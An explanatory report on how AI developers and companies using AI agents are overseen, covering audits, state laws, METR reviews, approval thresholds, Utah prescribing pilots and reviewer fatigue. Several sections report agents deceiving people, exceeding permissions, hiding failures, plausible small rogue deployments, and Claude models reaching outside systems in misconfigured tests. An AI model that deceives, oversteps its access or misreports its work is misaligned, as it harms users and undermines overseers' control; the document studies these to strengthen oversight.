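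Anthropic staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. They can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. In 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

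OpenAI's governance framework lists employee escalation, automated monitoring and user complaints among the ways to detect a safety incident. The company then uses an incident response plan to determine how serious the problem is and which teams must be told. This process suits an employee who has seen a model misbehave, but it is less clearly suited to one who thinks management has accepted too much risk, since there may be no incident to report.

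Channels like these are of little use if staff don't expect anyone to act. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and publicly explained why. He argued that the companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that they need to change their culture, not just follow specific rules or new laws. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that without a strong safety culture people will find ways to game any rules. A single resignation is weak evidence about a whole company, but few people were better placed than Robinson to compare the safety reports with the work behind them.

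Anthropic has published some of its own lapses. In 2024 it reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had made much difference to safety. The second is more worrying, because a test without those techniques can make a model look less capable than it is. The current policy adds an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the reviewers do not have to judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

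### What the EU code and three American states require

In Europe, the main guidance on dividing these duties is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but each company can choose who carries out the assessment.

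OpenAI has given oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. This gives European regulators an identifiable board to deal with. It is less clear how much those directors could do if the parent company's management disagreed with them.

American states have concentrated on publication and reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

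The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

Reporting deadlines affect how a developer has to organise its response to incidents. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its cause and extent, and the company works out whether the law requires a report. A team could take these steps one after another and still meet a 15-day deadline. With a 72-hour deadline, the lawyers probably need to hear of the problem while the engineers are still investigating it.

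### A proposal for internal audit

Gomez and colleagues think frontier developers should consider setting up internal audit, which most large companies in other industries already have. Developers already pay for or invite outside tests of particular models, and they hold security certifications. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independent checks the organisation as a whole, including whether it follows its own safety framework. Their proposal covers what auditors should examine, who should employ them, what they should have access to and how often they should carry out audits.

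Suppose a developer relies on a filter to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Auditors could test the model and the filter directly to see whether dangerous requests get through. They could check whether the surrounding systems log such requests and whether anyone responds to alerts. Or they could examine the governance, checking whether the right people approved the release and had the right information when they did.

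Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and produces results that go out of date fastest. Reviewing governance costs less, and the findings last longer because committees change less often than models. But a company with excellent paperwork can still have poor safeguards. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An audit that combined all three kinds of evidence would be the hardest to fool and also the most expensive.

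To keep the auditors independent, the head of internal audit would, under the proposal, report to the board, as in the three lines model, and stay separate from the product and safety teams. Auditors employed by the company would know its systems well and could work within its security arrangements, but outsiders might doubt their independence. Some of the best-qualified candidates would come from the safety teams, and they would need a cooling-off period before auditing anything they had helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent, but sensitive information would have to leave the company, and the firm might also hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which the developer employs its own head of audit and brings in specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can also change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit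 completely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Access to information is the most awkward part. Organisation charts and policies are easy to share, but auditors learn little from them about what happens in practice. Interviews and incident records are more informative, and logs, code and test results are more informative still. However, each extra person who can see the technical material increases the risk of a leak. The proposal suggests giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in secure rooms, or limiting how long they can see the most sensitive files. A developer could also restrict some material to the head of audit and let the outside specialists rely on checked answers to their questions. This is workable, although the specialists would have to trust the people who can see the material.

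Other industries usually audit high-risk areas every year and less risky ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a developer audited once a year could release three between audits. They would keep the annual cycle for governance and other things that change slowly. Safeguards that change faster might need auditing twice a year or every quarter, especially after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. For sudden problems, they suggest a narrower review lasting six to eight weeks, but even that would take up 40% to 50% of the time between two major releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but they would require a large initial investment and someone to oversee them.

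More auditing also leaves safety teams less time to work on safeguards, because they have to gather documents for auditors. After enough audits, staff may stop taking the audits seriously. The proposal draws on auditing standards and practice in other industries, but it includes no trial at an AI developer. It makes a good case that a gap exists, but it is still largely a guess whether internal audit would fill that gap at companies that move this fast and are often controlled by their founders.

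### Agents at work inside the developers

AI developers release major models only a few times a year, but their staff hand work to agents all day. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models. It therefore makes sense for researchers to spend more of their checking time on serving code than on monitoring.

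Anthropic also relies heavily on its own models. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to Calvin's list of criticisms, which thezvi reproduces. Amodei regards this as ordinary business. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "leads", because the person nominally in charge of such a task might check every step or hardly look at it.

How an agent behaves when it cannot do the work matters for oversight. Stopping to ask for help takes the company some time, but if the agent hands over a bad result as though it were finished, somebody has to notice. *Progress Report* (2026) describes the first attempt by METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to study this across several companies. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how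 the companies used them. Agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR also considered whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these findings may already understate the danger.

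Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the company's internal safeguards into two groups. The first group blocks actions before they can do harm. It includes reviews of code changes, software that stops suspicious actions, and sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can work without reaching other systems. The second group reviews agents' actions afterwards. This division is close to the distinction between real-time and systemic oversight, except that AI does much of the monitoring.

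Several incidents in 2026 showed how both can fail. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The tests were meant to be simulations without internet access, and the models had been told so, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude might have been online. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

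Anthropic's earlier search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found another set of tests that had also been online, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

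People could not have done this work by hand. At one transcript a minute, a single full-time reader would need more than a year for the original 141,000 and more than four thousand years for the larger set. But the AI agent used for the first search missed a whole set of transcripts. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a 72-hour reporting deadline has no effect until someone notices the incident. This one came to light partly because an outsider was about to look at the records.

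Anthropic plans to extend this kind of monitoring to all critical work on AI development, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It would keep central logs of the work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. This would make gaps like the one in July less likely, but it would also make the company more dependent on AI to check AI, and someone would need to test the monitoring AI.

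### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic's 186-page August Risk Report covers three dangers. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such models in high-stakes settings was low. It argued that its models were unlikely to be capable of much covert harm, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

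METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Anthropic is working hard to remove those limits, so a case for safety that depends on them gets weaker with each new model.

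The reviewers criticised the rest of the argument, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But as long as companies hold a veto, the public cannot know whether harsher reviews have gone unpublished.

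METR had far more access for its next assessment. From mid-August to late October, its researchers analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's best guess was that AI was largely responsible, but it acknowledged that the speed-up might not extend to messier work that is harder to grade. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

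The result matters under Anthropic's own policy, which sets a threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI, whereas METR compared one year with the one before, so the two doublings are not quite the same. Still, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

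Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above the policy's threshold and the public version leaves out important information. But the company itself decides whether a model is above the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review in other cases, and since April 2026 it has also had to approve the choice of reviewer. These powers are a useful safeguard if the company is slow to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold.

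Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside experts work inside the companies as "embedded evaluators". Anthropic's evaluators would have about the same access as employees, so they could watch training and talk to staff instead of relying on a finished report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators can examine and publish.

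Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further difficulty. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's policy already bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. The joint business group may not count as a financial interest if the term is limited to owning shares, but it gives Accenture a commercial reason to avoid writing a harsh report.

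## How oversight is built into routine work

An ordinary employee is usually best placed to catch an AI agent's everyday mistakes, long before an auditor or evaluator looks at the work. Whether that employee sees a mistake depends on where the organisation has placed its checks. It can require a person to approve every action before the agent takes it, or only actions above a certain level of risk. It can let the agent work alone and pass unusual cases to a person. It can also have someone check a sample of the finished work, or watch totals and trends without opening individual cases.

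### Five arrangements compared

| | Errors it can catch | What it costs | Who usually holds it | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | Any error visible in a single case | The most staff time, and all the work waits | Front-line reviewers | Suitable if there are few enough to read carefully |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Visible errors in the kinds of action the organisation has classed as risky | Less staff time, and only the risky work waits | Front-line reviewers, within limits a middle manager sets | Usually the best choice, if all of them fall above the threshold |
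| Review of flagged exceptions | Errors in cases that look unusual to the system | Varies with the number of flags | Experienced reviewers or specialists | Only as an addition to approval |
| Sampling afterwards | Errors in the sampled cases | Whatever the organisation decides to spend | Supervisors or a quality team | Too late for the case itself |
| Monitoring totals and trends | Drift, clusters and faults that many cases share | Little staff time, but good records | Middle managers and the risk team | Too late, though it may prevent the next one |

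Requiring a person to approve every action is easy to explain but hard to keep up. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the requests may deserve approval, but Anthropic also attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, where people who get too many requests stop reading them closely. Even a careful approver can miss a problem that is visible only across several cases. For example, if a dishonest supplier splits one false bill into ten invoices of £450, a clerk approving them one at a time may see ten ordinary payments.

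A threshold, such as the manufacturer's £500 limit, lets reviewers concentrate on the actions that could do most harm. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, says organisations that use agents should require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The size of a payment is an imperfect guide to how much is at stake or whether the payment can be reversed. If the agent overpays a regular supplier by £5,000, the supplier can take it off the next bill, but £300 sent to a fraudster probably can't be recovered. The manufacturer therefore blocks payments to new bank details whatever the amount.

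A threshold for single actions can also miss a risk that builds up over a long task. Singapore's framework, as summarised in the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, says human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. In practice the opposite seems to happen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set more of the complex tasks. A checkpoint for the whole task is a partial remedy. For example, a supervisor could review the day's complete list of payments before the agent releases them.

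Software can estimate the risk of an action when no simple rule separates risky actions from safe ones. Anthropic offers such software to Claude Code users who are tired of constant approval requests. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test on 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let 17% through. A more cautious version let 6.6% of those through but stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions. If agents took 1,000 actions an hour, nearly all harmless, the first version would needlessly stop about four an hour and the cautious one about 85. The 17% and 6.6% figures are imprecise because they come from only 52 cases, and Anthropic advises against using the software in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

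Exception review suits work in which most cases are routine and the difficult ones look different, such as an invoice with no matching purchase order. Some agents can flag difficult cases themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not always have asked at the right moments. An agent also has no reason to ask when it misreads a total but is confident in the result. METR found that some agents hide their failures, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own flags before an irreversible action.

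Sampling lets the company set the cost of review in advance. A random 10% sample will contain about a tenth of the errors, and reviewers will miss some of those. Sampling is therefore mainly useful for estimating, within statistical limits, how often the agent goes wrong, and for finding out what kinds of mistake it makes.

Monitoring totals can reveal faults that are hard to see in single cases. But an average may stay steady while errors double for one supplier and fall for the others, so the head of finance operations needs figures for each supplier and site as well as the total.

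Only approval guarantees that a person sees an irreversible action before it happens. But sometimes the company can make the action reversible for a while by delaying it. If payments are sent at four o'clock instead of the moment the agent drafts them, a clerk who finds an error at three can still cancel the payment.

### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose the manufacturer now runs forty agents, and each takes 25 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. If 10% of these actions need approval and a careful check takes three minutes, each hour's 100 checks take 300 minutes, enough to occupy five full-time reviewers. Two reviewers would have only 72 seconds for each check.

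The general formula is:

reviewers needed = agents × actions per agent per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

| | Cases per hour | Reviewers needed at three minutes each | Time per case with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 1,000 | 50 | 7 seconds |
| Approve 10% | 100 | 5 | 72 seconds |
| Approve 4% | 40 | 2 | 3 minutes |
| Approve 10%, with eighty agents | 200 | 10 | 36 seconds |
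| Approve 10% and sample 5% of the rest | 145 | 7.25 | 50 seconds |

The number of agents is probably the easiest of these quantities to change without thinking about review. The IT department might add forty agents in an afternoon, but hiring and training five more reviewers would take months.

Raising the threshold so that only 4% of actions need approval would let two reviewers keep spending three minutes on each, but it would also let another 60 actions an hour through without approval. If one in a hundred of these is wrong, the agents will make about five errors that nobody has a chance to stop in an eight-hour day.

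Carefully reviewing the 40 riskiest cases is better than rushing through all 100 only if the threshold is good enough at picking out the dangerous ones. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and a hurried one catches 50%. Careful review then catches more errors only if those 40 cases contain more than 62.5% of them. If the threshold works no better than chance, they will contain about 40%, and the company would do better to rush through all 100.

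Sampled reviews are easier to staff than approvals because they can wait. Checking 5% of the 900 actions an hour that need no approval takes two and a quarter reviewers. A 1% sample is nine cases an hour, which takes less than half of one reviewer's time and can be left for a quiet afternoon. Approvals hold up the work until a reviewer is free. If 130 arrive in an hour instead of the average 100, five reviewers fall 18 minutes behind, and they can't catch up while requests keep arriving at the average rate. The company needs a sixth or seventh reviewer to allow for breaks and busy hours. If the agents also work through nights and weekends, keeping five reviewers on duty takes 840 hours a week, or 21 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays.

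Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could take up much less of reviewers' time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the forty agents would take eight irreversible actions an hour, and one reviewer could check them all in 24 minutes. The manufacturer shouldn't plan on this figure, because Claude classified the actions and nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can often undo a change. An agent that mainly makes payments will probably take a much higher share of irreversible actions.

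Users who find constant approval too slow may turn it off themselves. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who haven't approved each step also have more reason to interrupt, and the figures don't show how many bad actions went unnoticed. Watching can replace approval only if the person can stop the agent in time.

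### Escalation and the authority to stop

An escalation route needs a named person to answer, a deadline for their answer, and a rule for what happens if they don't reply. For irreversible actions, the safest rule is usually that the agent waits. Anthropic's risk-estimating software has a similar rule for agents that keep attempting blocked actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask.

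The Utah Office of AI Policy, which supervises several medical AI pilots, requires companies to treat an escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also states that patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and that pharmacists can refer any AI-generated refill directly to one of the company's physicians. A pharmacist may notice something that neither the AI nor the company's own reviewers could see.

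If the fault lies in the system, someone also needs the authority to stop it. On 10 October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued that companies should treat AI models as potential insider threats. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that he wants an authorised person always to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that an agent can send emails or change records before anyone notices a mistake, so this control must work even if the model has not detected a problem.

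Two of Nadella's other principles make the brake more dependable. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026), he says a model should not be able to grant itself permissions or override its safeguards. He also wants people to be able to reconstruct events without relying on the model's own account, so every meaningful action should leave a tamper-resistant record, which sampling also requires.

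Nadella doesn't say who the authorised person should be. Together, the manufacturer's forty agents take an action every 3.6 seconds. If a clerk who sees something wrong needs 15 minutes to reach a manager with the authority to stop them, the agents will take another 250 actions. This is a good reason to let clerks pause the agents themselves. A mistaken pause delays some payments, which usually does less harm than letting a serious fault continue. Restarting is less urgent, so the company can leave that decision to a manager who has found out what went wrong.

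Stopping everything is also a drastic response to a fault in one agent. A clerk should be able to reject one payment, pause one agent or, in an emergency, pause all forty. IT staff should be able to cut off the agents' access to the bank in case the pause fails. After a stop, somebody has to work out which tasks the agents had finished. If an agent stops partway through 200 payments and nobody knows which ones went out, restarting it could pay some suppliers twice. The company should practise all this, including how staff will pay urgent bills by hand.

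### How Utah loosens oversight in stages

In Utah, an AI system run by the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne medicines since 5 October 2026 without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their face and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight medicines that patients apply to the skin, as described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot runs for a year, with oversight in three stages:

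| | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, with two physicians approving each | Before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 patients | Every prescription | Weekly, after the AI has sent it |
| Later patients | A sample of at least 10% | Monthly |

Exception review and monitoring continue throughout. The system must block certain patients or escalate their cases, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Utah calls these rules "hard stops". Nolla also sends the state regular figures on escalations, complaints and how often physicians agree with the AI.

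Acne is a sensible condition for testing AI prescribing because the most likely side effects of the permitted medicines are redness, dryness and peeling, and the AI may not prescribe stronger drugs such as isotretinoin. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it is less willing to test a use of AI when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

After reaching the hundredth patient, Nolla must still meet three conditions to move to the next stage, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, the system must not have missed any hard stops, and the state must approve the move.

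A 95% agreement requirement allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions, and missing an allergy is much more serious than preferring a different cream. Doctronic, whose AI recommends renewals of existing prescriptions in an earlier pilot, graded the AI's disagreements with physicians by medical risk. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports none above "minor-to-moderate" after about three months. Nolla's pilot would produce better evidence if it graded disagreements the same way.

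Automation bias can also inflate the agreement rate, so the test would be stronger if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The rate at which the two physicians agree with each other provides a useful baseline. Agreeing with the AI 95% of the time is very good if they agree with each other 94% of the time, but rather poor if they agree with each other 99% of the time.

The hard-stop requirement has a different weakness. If only two pregnant patients have applied, the state can learn very little from a perfect record on pregnancy. The state should therefore ask how many patients each hard stop has caught, and add test cases for the stops that are rarely triggered. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those would help if they included enough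 patients the system should block.

Utah requires closer agreement in another pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% on the next 1,000 (at most nine). The higher standard seems reasonable for riskier drugs, although Nolla's AI has the harder job of choosing a new treatment.

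The state has also tightened Doctronic's conditions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250, so the company can't use a good record on one group to relax checks on another. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges a letter of concern from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Utah refused to suspend the pilot but removed two drugs from it.

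Who collects the evidence also matters. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes Doctronic's results after five months. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The company also benefits if the state loosens its oversight. Utah has since started an independent review. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the prescription reviews, which should make the results more trustworthy from the start.

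Some doctors think no such evidence would justify the later stages. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk. Utah officials reply that patients are also harmed when they can't get or afford an appointment. They have a fair point, but the state still had no robust evidence of benefits after three months of the Doctronic pilot. Evidence that patients get treatment they would otherwise have missed should count towards each step, along with evidence of safety.

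Utah has also decided in advance which events will bring back full physician review. A company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer prescribe independently, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. These triggers suit sudden failures better than a gradual decline. The state could reasonably also require full review when agreement in the monthly sample falls below 95%, and after any major update to the model. New groups of patients should also start at full review. Nolla's adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, and a good record with adults would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform with younger patients.

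Returning to a stricter stage of review requires staff as well as a rule. If Nolla's AI wrote 2,000 prescriptions a month, checking a 10% sample would take 200 reviews. Having one physician check every prescription would take 2,000, and having two approve each one, as in the first stage, would take 4,000. If the company doesn't have doctors ready to do this, patients will have to wait. Most people with acne can manage a delay, but it could be dangerous for someone who has run out of blood-pressure tablets.

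### What makes an oversight job workable

Reviewers also need a job they can understand and keep doing well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with twelve psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience, in four groups of three. Participants each had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had marked, less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better screen on paper.

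Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient and that they couldn't have finished that way. Some felt bored, frustrated or useless. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI but slipped back into grading because the answers looked like the exams they used to mark.

After reflection, the participants preferred to concentrate on part of the work. Some wanted to check answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be less reliable, and others looked for students it might have failed unfairly. One participant who looked for unfair failures enjoyed the work more than colleagues who looked for undeserved points, because it could help someone. But a company can't let reviewers choose cases only by how satisfying they are, because undeserved passes would be missed if everyone looked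 for unfair failures.

Faas and colleagues identified four needs among overseers, who wanted to understand their role, know the AI's strengths and weaknesses, make a meaningful contribution, and have contact with colleagues and with the AI. They linked these needs to the SMART model from work psychology, in which good work is stimulating, can be mastered, allows some autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. They then derived twelve points for designers to consider.

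Two groups of participants left the accept and reject buttons for individual answers out of their designs, to discourage people from grading each one. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. A screen without the buttons would suit a supervisor who samples finished payments, but a clerk who approves payments before they are sent needs them. The company therefore has to choose the type of checkpoint before it designs the screen, and tell reviewers which job they are doing.

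Other improvements have drawbacks. Telling overseers how many errors they have caught can show them that their work matters, but telling them how many answers remain unchecked could lead them to go back to grading everything. Some participants wanted the AI to seem more like a colleague, and one group made it a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that such designs could make overseers trust the AI too much. Contact with other reviewers seems safer. Another group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers. A similar board might help clerks at the manufacturer's three sites spot a shared fault.

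Twelve people aged 20 to 32, doing one short exercise, can't represent everyone who oversees AI. The study also didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it gives managers ideas to try but doesn't show that the new screens would make review more accurate. A better screen also can't fix an excessive workload. Faas and colleagues suggest combining dull oversight with other tasks and advise supervisors not to assign more than people can manage. Some participants felt so responsible for the students' marks that they were willing to finish the checking in their free time. A manager who saw only that all the checks were complete wouldn't know that the job needed more people.

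## How workload, fatigue and lost skill weaken review

The standard explanation of why people struggle to supervise automatic systems comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper discusses industrial plants and aircraft, but most of its argument also applies to a clerk who approves an AI agent's payments.

When designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

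Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting until the process swings back and forth around its target. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time to do so.

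Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more into account, the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

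The points about speed matter less in an office, where an invoice can usually wait while a clerk thinks, but the point about knowledge matters at least as much. Bainbridge worried that operators were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire them. Similarly, a clerk who matched invoices for ten years may know that one supplier always bills separately for pallets, while someone hired to approve an agent's drafts has had little chance to learn this.

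Review can weaken for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Reviewers may have too many cases for the time available, or their attention may drift because errors are rare. They may accept the AI's answer despite evidence against it, or they may have lost the skill to tell whether it is right.

### Too many cases for the time

A reviewer with 72 seconds for a three-minute check has to skip part of it. The strain of trying to keep up is harder to calculate. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. "Brain fry" is its term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

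Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced this kind of fatigue. Among those who had, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those who had not.

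The survey relies on self-reports and shows only a correlation. Companies may assign the most oversight work to people whose jobs were already demanding, and people who are tired for other reasons may find checking harder. Some workers said they made more small mistakes, but the survey did not count the errors they missed.

The kind of work that AI replaces also seems to matter. BCG notes that workers can avoid emotional exhaustion when AI takes over repetitive tasks and leaves time for more creative ones. A clerk who no longer types in invoices may be better off, unless the company fills the time with more drafts to check, as seems to happen. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, in which University of California, Berkeley researchers found that AI tools could increase employees' workload and lead to more burnout.

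Checking can take more effort than doing the job. Bainbridge mentions a study from 1980 in which a system performed worse when its operator had help from a computer. The operator made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer was extra work. In the workshops by Faas and colleagues, the people who re-marked every exam answer had the same problem.

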